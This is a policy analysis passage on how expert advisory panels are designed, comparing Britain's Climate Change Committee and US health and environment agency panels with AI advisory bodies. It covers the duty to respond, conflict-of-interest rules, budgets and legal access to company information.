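The EU's scientific panel can send an alert about a dangerous model, but the AI Office can close it without telling the public why. When the Commission wrote the panel's rules, it could have required the Office to publish its reasons. Whoever sets up a panel makes many such choices, often before appointing anyone. Eight of them most directly affect sponsor control, industry capture and empty legitimation. One is whether to impose a duty to respond, which legally requires the sponsor to answer advice in public and explain any departure from it.

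| Choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel may choose some questions | Terms of reference that omit unwelcome options | Case studies | Work on matters nobody is ready to decide | Ignore reports that nobody requested |
| Outsiders share in appointments; members serve fixed terms | Ministers pick allies or dismiss critics | Good evidence of the problem, little on the remedy | Poor members are hard to remove | Leave seats empty, or let a critic's term lapse |
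| Panel employs its own secretariat | Officials write the conclusions | Interviews and case studies | Salaries, and less knowledge of the ministry | Withhold documents |
| Members disclose financial ties, step aside or may not serve | Industry capture | Studies of drug advisers' votes, with mixed results | Loss of some experts | Fund members' laboratories, or groups that speak at meetings |
| Panel publishes its advice and dissents | Ministers claim support they did not get | Case studies | Members may speak less freely | Publish a flattering summary, or seek advice informally |
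| Duty to respond | Ministers ignore advice in silence | One large study without a comparison group | Officials' time | Answer late or vaguely |
| Sponsor cannot easily cut the budget | Financial pressure on the panel | Research on regulators | Less control over public money | Add tasks without adding money |
| Legal right to company information | Companies decide what the panel sees | Untested proposals for AI | Risk of leaks | Send documents late, or far too many |

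### How Britain's Climate Change Committee works

Britain's Climate Change Committee combines most of these choices, and researchers have studied it for years. The *Climate Change Act 2008* created it to advise on cutting emissions and to check what the government does. Its main work follows a fixed cycle:

1. The committee recommends a carbon budget, which is a cap on the country's emissions over five years. Parliament sets each cap about 12 years before the period begins.
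2. Ministers may propose a higher or lower cap, but both Houses of Parliament must approve it, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains.
3. Every year the committee reports to Parliament on progress.
4. The minister must answer the points in that report by 15 October, under *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change* of the Act.

Ministers must also obtain the committee's advice, and take it into account, before they change the 2050 target, so they cannot avoid an unwelcome opinion by not asking for one. The FDA can do that with most drugs.

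*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes how the committee was organised after its first ten years. The prime minister appoints the chair for five years. Other ministers appoint the members, but the chair leads the search, and members' terms do not follow the electoral cycle. The committee had a secretariat of about 30, which did the core analysis itself, whereas most Norwegian commissions rely on secretaries from the ministries.

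Ministers still had ways to apply pressure. They had rejected some proposed members and were slow to approve others. Most of the committee's money, about £3.7 million a year, came from two of the ministries whose work it assessed. It had 14 per cent less to spend on its advice for the fifth carbon budget than for the fourth, and lost another 8 per cent the year after. Averchenkova and colleagues call the committee's financial dependence on government a clear shortcoming, because research on regulators links financial autonomy to independence in practice. But they found no sign that this dependence had weakened the committee's advice.

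The committee cannot compel ministers to act. It relies on the embarrassment that a critical report causes and on the chance that a campaign group will take the government to court over its legal targets.

### Accepted targets and refused policies

Parliament has usually adopted the targets that the committee recommended.

| Advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050 (2008) | Adopted |
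| First three budgets, to reach a 34 per cent cut by 2020 | Adopted |
| Fourth budget: a 50 per cent cut by 2025, with tighter second and third budgets | Fourth budget adopted subject to a review; earlier budgets left alone |
| Review of the fourth budget: no grounds for a change (2014) | Budget kept |
| Fifth budget: a 57 per cent cut by 2030, counting international shipping | Adopted in 2016 without shipping |
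| Seventh budget: an 87 per cent cut by 2038–2042, counting international aviation and shipping | Adopted in June 2026 |

The fourth budget is the best evidence of influence. The Treasury opposed the committee's recommendations in 2011, yet Parliament adopted the recommended level and the government kept it after the review. The seventh budget is weaker evidence, because the Labour government of 2026 already favoured ambitious targets. When the government proposed that budget, the minister told Parliament that it had agreed with the committee's "independent advice" (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026)). The minister's statement used the advice to legitimate the budget, though the advice may also have changed its level.

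The advice on shipping took ten years to succeed, and a temporary commission would have dissolved long before then. According to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change*, regulations put before Parliament with the seventh carbon budget count Britain's share of international aviation and shipping emissions from the sixth budget onwards.

Ministers have been far less willing to accept advice on particular policies. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) classified the government's written responses to 592 recommendations the committee made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent, hardly any in full. They rejected nearly half and gave a non-committal answer to the rest. The committee repeatedly called for more action on carbon capture, low-carbon heating, farm emissions and the overheating of buildings, with little result.

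A distant emissions cap is politically easier for a minister to accept than a rule about boilers or flights. The minister will probably have left office before a cap for 2038 takes effect, but the rule can lose votes at the next election. In Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Debate* (2025), an MP complained that the government had ruled out managing demand for flights despite the Climate Change Committee's advice. The committee has since warned ministers about expanding Heathrow airport and weakening sales targets for electric cars, according to the news list in its *Carbon budgets, targets and progress*.

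Ministers were over four times more likely to accept advice on cutting emissions if it covered several sectors rather than one. They were nearly five times more likely to accept a recommendation on preparing for a warmer climate if the committee had made it before. That suggests repeating advice helps, although the committee may also repeat advice that it senses ministers are about to accept.

CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, reports that the government was less likely to accept advice on emissions if it included numerical targets or deadlines. A panel could therefore raise its acceptance rate by leaving out numbers and dates, but that would make it harder to tell whether ministers had followed the advice they accepted. Dudley and colleagues did not check how many accepted recommendations the government carried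 out.

### What the duty to respond achieves

The duty to respond makes this record possible because it requires ministers to put their refusals in writing. It has not forced them to agree, or always to meet the 15 October deadline. Ministers can extend the deadline by order, and in 2023 *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved it to 31 October. The UK Government's response to the 2022 report, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), did not appear until 30 March 2023.

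Ministers can also meet the duty without committing to much new action. In its 2023 response, the government said it was acting on 85 per cent of the committee's priority recommendations, but the Institution of Civil Engineers pointed out that it was doing so mainly through existing commitments (ICE's *UK govt response to net zero lacks clarity urgency*).

The committee's reports may matter more to Parliament than to the ministers who respond to them. Averchenkova and colleagues counted 856 mentions of the committee in parliamentary debates between December 2008 and May 2018. For every 100 mentions of climate change, there were about 7 of the committee in 2010 and 13 in 2017. In the debates on the first five carbon budgets, about two-thirds of the references to the committee that took a position on the government were critical of it, which suggests that the committee does more than endorse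 ministers' decisions.

The same researchers concluded in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021) that the committee works mainly as a trusted source of information, and they found little sign that it merely justifies choices already made. One of them, Sam Fankhauser, is a former member of the committee, but anyone can repeat the count of mentions. A mention is still weak evidence of influence, because opposition politicians may quote the committee to support what they already believed, which is Boswell's substantiating use.

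Nobody has isolated the effect of the duty to respond from that of the committee's staff, its reputation or the legal targets. More than 40 countries have climate advisory bodies, so researchers could compare the countries that have this duty with those that don't. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, a review of more than 20 papers, found that these bodies can help governments raise their ambitions. However, countries that create strong advisers may have been more ambitious from the start.

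### The limits of a legal foundation

A statute protects a panel only while Parliament wants to keep the statute. The Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*), with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had promised in October 2025 to repeal the whole Climate Change Act (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2025). In September 2026 the Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded that the political consensus behind British climate policy had broken down (*Zero sum game*, 2026). It blamed high gas prices and the cost of living, and did not attribute the change to the design of the advice.

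Some critics think the design gives unelected experts too much power. Annabel Denham complained in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee was "acting like an eco-activist NGO" and making pronouncements on ever more subjects. A panel that can choose its own subjects does risk drifting away from what its members know best. But ministers have refused nearly half of the committee's recommendations, which suggests that it doesn't govern. The complaint is more convincing when applied to the targets, which bind later governments. The Commons did not hold a full debate on the sixth budget in 2021.

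### How US agencies consult their panels

The United States has no single rule on when an agency must consult its experts or explain why it disagrees with them. In 2023, before Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee, Daval and Kesselheim compared the FDA's drug committees with prominent panels at three other health and environment agencies.

| Panel | When the agency consults it | What members produce | If the agency disagrees |
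|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | Mostly when the FDA chooses | Votes on questions that staff write | The FDA gives reasons inconsistently |
| EPA clean air committee | By law, at each five-yearly review of air standards | A written report, with room for dissents | The EPA must explain why in its proposed rule |
| CDC vaccine committee | By custom, on every new vaccine | Votes on the exact wording of a recommendation | CDC guidance promises reasons and a public notice |
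| Medicare evidence committee | When a case meets published criteria, such as conflicting studies | Scores from 1 to 5 for confidence in the evidence | No procedure in the comparison |

The FDA's record shows how little a duty to give reasons can achieve. Under the 2007 law on referrals, if the agency doesn't consult a committee about a drug, it must give its reasons in its decision letter to the company. In January 2023 it approved lecanemab, a disputed Alzheimer's drug, without consulting a committee, and explained in one sentence that the drug raised no new or unexpected issues for its class. It called a committee meeting that June, after public criticism, when it was considering full approval. Until 2025, the FDA also generally kept its rejection letters confidential.

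The EPA has a legal duty to explain why it rejects its panel's advice, but the CDC's promise to do so is only guidance. If the CDC director disagrees with the vaccine committee, staff should send the committee the reasons, let it reconsider and then publish a notice for 30 days of public comment. In 2021 the director overruled the committee on Covid-19 boosters for workers at high risk, and Daval and Kesselheim could find no such notice. A legal duty is harder to ignore, but an agency can still reject the advice. Under George W. Bush, the EPA's head rejected the clean air committee's advice on particles and ozone even though the law required an explanation.

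How members vote also affects what the public learns. A yes-or-no vote on the decision itself makes it obvious when the agency later disagrees, but hides members' doubts. Medicare's confidence scores show these doubts, unless the agency reports only the average. In 2018 Medicare asked panel members how confident they were that hospitals new to a type of heart-valve replacement should already have performed a minimum number of valve operations. The average was 3.78, but individual scores ran from 1 to 5, so at least one member had little or no confidence. Daval and Kesselheim propose asking both kinds of question. They also want the FDA to consult its committees by default on certain kinds of drug and to explain each disagreement in full. These proposals are reasoned, but no agency has tested them against its current practice.

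### Do strict conflict rules shrink the pool of experts?

There is little evidence on how many good experts an agency loses when it bars people with industry ties. US law generally forbids people with a financial conflict from advising on a decision unless the agency grants a waiver. Congress capped the FDA's waivers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012, but fewer than 1 per cent of the agency's advisers took part with a waiver between 2012 and 2018. The FDA may have found enough experts without conflicts, or it may have gone without some it wanted. The figure also leaves out ties that only create the appearance of a conflict, which are much more common.

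Daval and Kesselheim cite evidence both for and against excluding advisers with conflicts of interest. In a sample of 16 meetings from 2005 and 2006, advisers who needed waivers had slightly more publications, citations and years of experience than the others, so excluding them would have removed some expertise. But a study of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009 found fewer safety problems after approval where the FDA had consulted a committee with few or no conflicts. Safety problems are a closer measure of the quality of advice than vote counts are, although the FDA chose which drugs its committees reviewed, and those may have differed from the rest.

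Balance can also conflict with expertise. The same review cites an analysis of votes from 1997 to 2012 in which patient representatives had 26 to 54 per cent higher odds of supporting a drug than experts without conflicts, while consumer representatives had 25 to 30 per cent lower odds. An agency that adds only one kind of representative may tilt a close vote, even if no member has taken money from a company. The Climate Change Committee avoids this by choosing members for their technical knowledge and consulting interest groups separately, but it gives up the wider support that the German nuclear waste committee won by giving such groups seats.

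The case for excluding current company employees from an AI panel's decisions is stronger than that for excluding everyone with ties to AI companies. A panel can still question employees as witnesses, but it cannot easily replace every academic who depends on companies' computing power.

### Independence, candour and speed

A panel with its own staff may know less about what a ministry can actually do. The Climate Change Committee reduces this problem by talking constantly with officials and companies while it prepares its advice. Lord Deben, its chair in 2018, was a former Conservative environment minister who could speak for it in the House of Lords, and he alone made 5.8 per cent of the mentions of the committee in Parliament. Such access depends on the person, and a politically connected chair may be less willing to embarrass old colleagues.

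Openness can make members more cautious, since few people like to change their minds in public. A panel can reduce this effect by discussing drafts in private and then publishing the evidence, the votes and any dissents. It can also have members vote simultaneously, as the FDA has done since 2008. The FDA previously used a sequential show of hands, which let members see how their colleagues voted before voting themselves. Simultaneous voting should encourage honest votes even when the public is watching.

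Expert review can be quick. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 without convening a committee, and had to withdraw the authorisation within months. That December it quickly convened its advisers on the first two Covid-19 vaccines before authorising them, which was possible because the committee already had standing members. The Climate Change Committee published its advice on the seventh carbon budget 16 months before Parliament voted, a cycle that would be too slow for AI. An AI panel could keep a fixed yearly report and add short warnings, as the UN panel has done, provided that other experts review each warning soon afterwards.

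### What access laws could add

A company must give the FDA its trial results to get a drug approved, which gives drug panels an advantage that most AI bodies lack. Wei and colleagues recommend legal access requirements for AI, research funding independent of industry, and stronger conflict-of-interest reviews. They derived these proposals from the ways companies gain influence, but did not test them. They offer no remedy for influence that comes from companies' status or social ties with officials, and ask for more research.

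Access would not settle every question about a model's safety. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a general-purpose model can attempt almost any task people can describe, so testers have no complete list of correct answers to check it against. They want a national safety body for public services with the independence and authority to produce its own evidence. It would need skilled testers as well as documents, and secure computers to store what companies hand over.

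### Which choices the AI bodies have made

No AI body yet has the Climate Change Committee's combination of its own staff, a fixed reporting date and a public response from ministers. The marks below refer to the bodies already described, and temporary commissions are marked as they were while active.

| Choice | National councils | Temporary commissions (US, California) | AI safety institutes (Britain, US) | Scientific panels (UN, EU) |
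|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses some questions | Ireland yes; in Canada the prime minister helps to choose | Only within a set task | Only within limits set by ministers | UN yes, within its scope; EU partly |
| Appointments beyond one leader's control | No | US mostly; California no | No | UN yes; EU no, but dismissal requires a breach of the rules |
| Own secretariat | Canada no | US yes; in California the academics wrote the report | Own staff, whom the government employs | No |
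| Conflict rule | Canada's 2019 council: members step aside | Did not stop the US chair investing in AI | Staff may come from AI companies | UN disclosure; EU bars company employees |
| Publishes freely | Canada's 2019 council no | Yes | Britain mostly; US no | UN yes; EU alerts may stay secret |
| Duty to respond | No | No | No | UN no; EU officials must assess alerts but need not publish reasons |
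| Protected budget | No | No | No | No |
| Legal access to company information | No | No | No | UN no; EU partly, through the AI Office |
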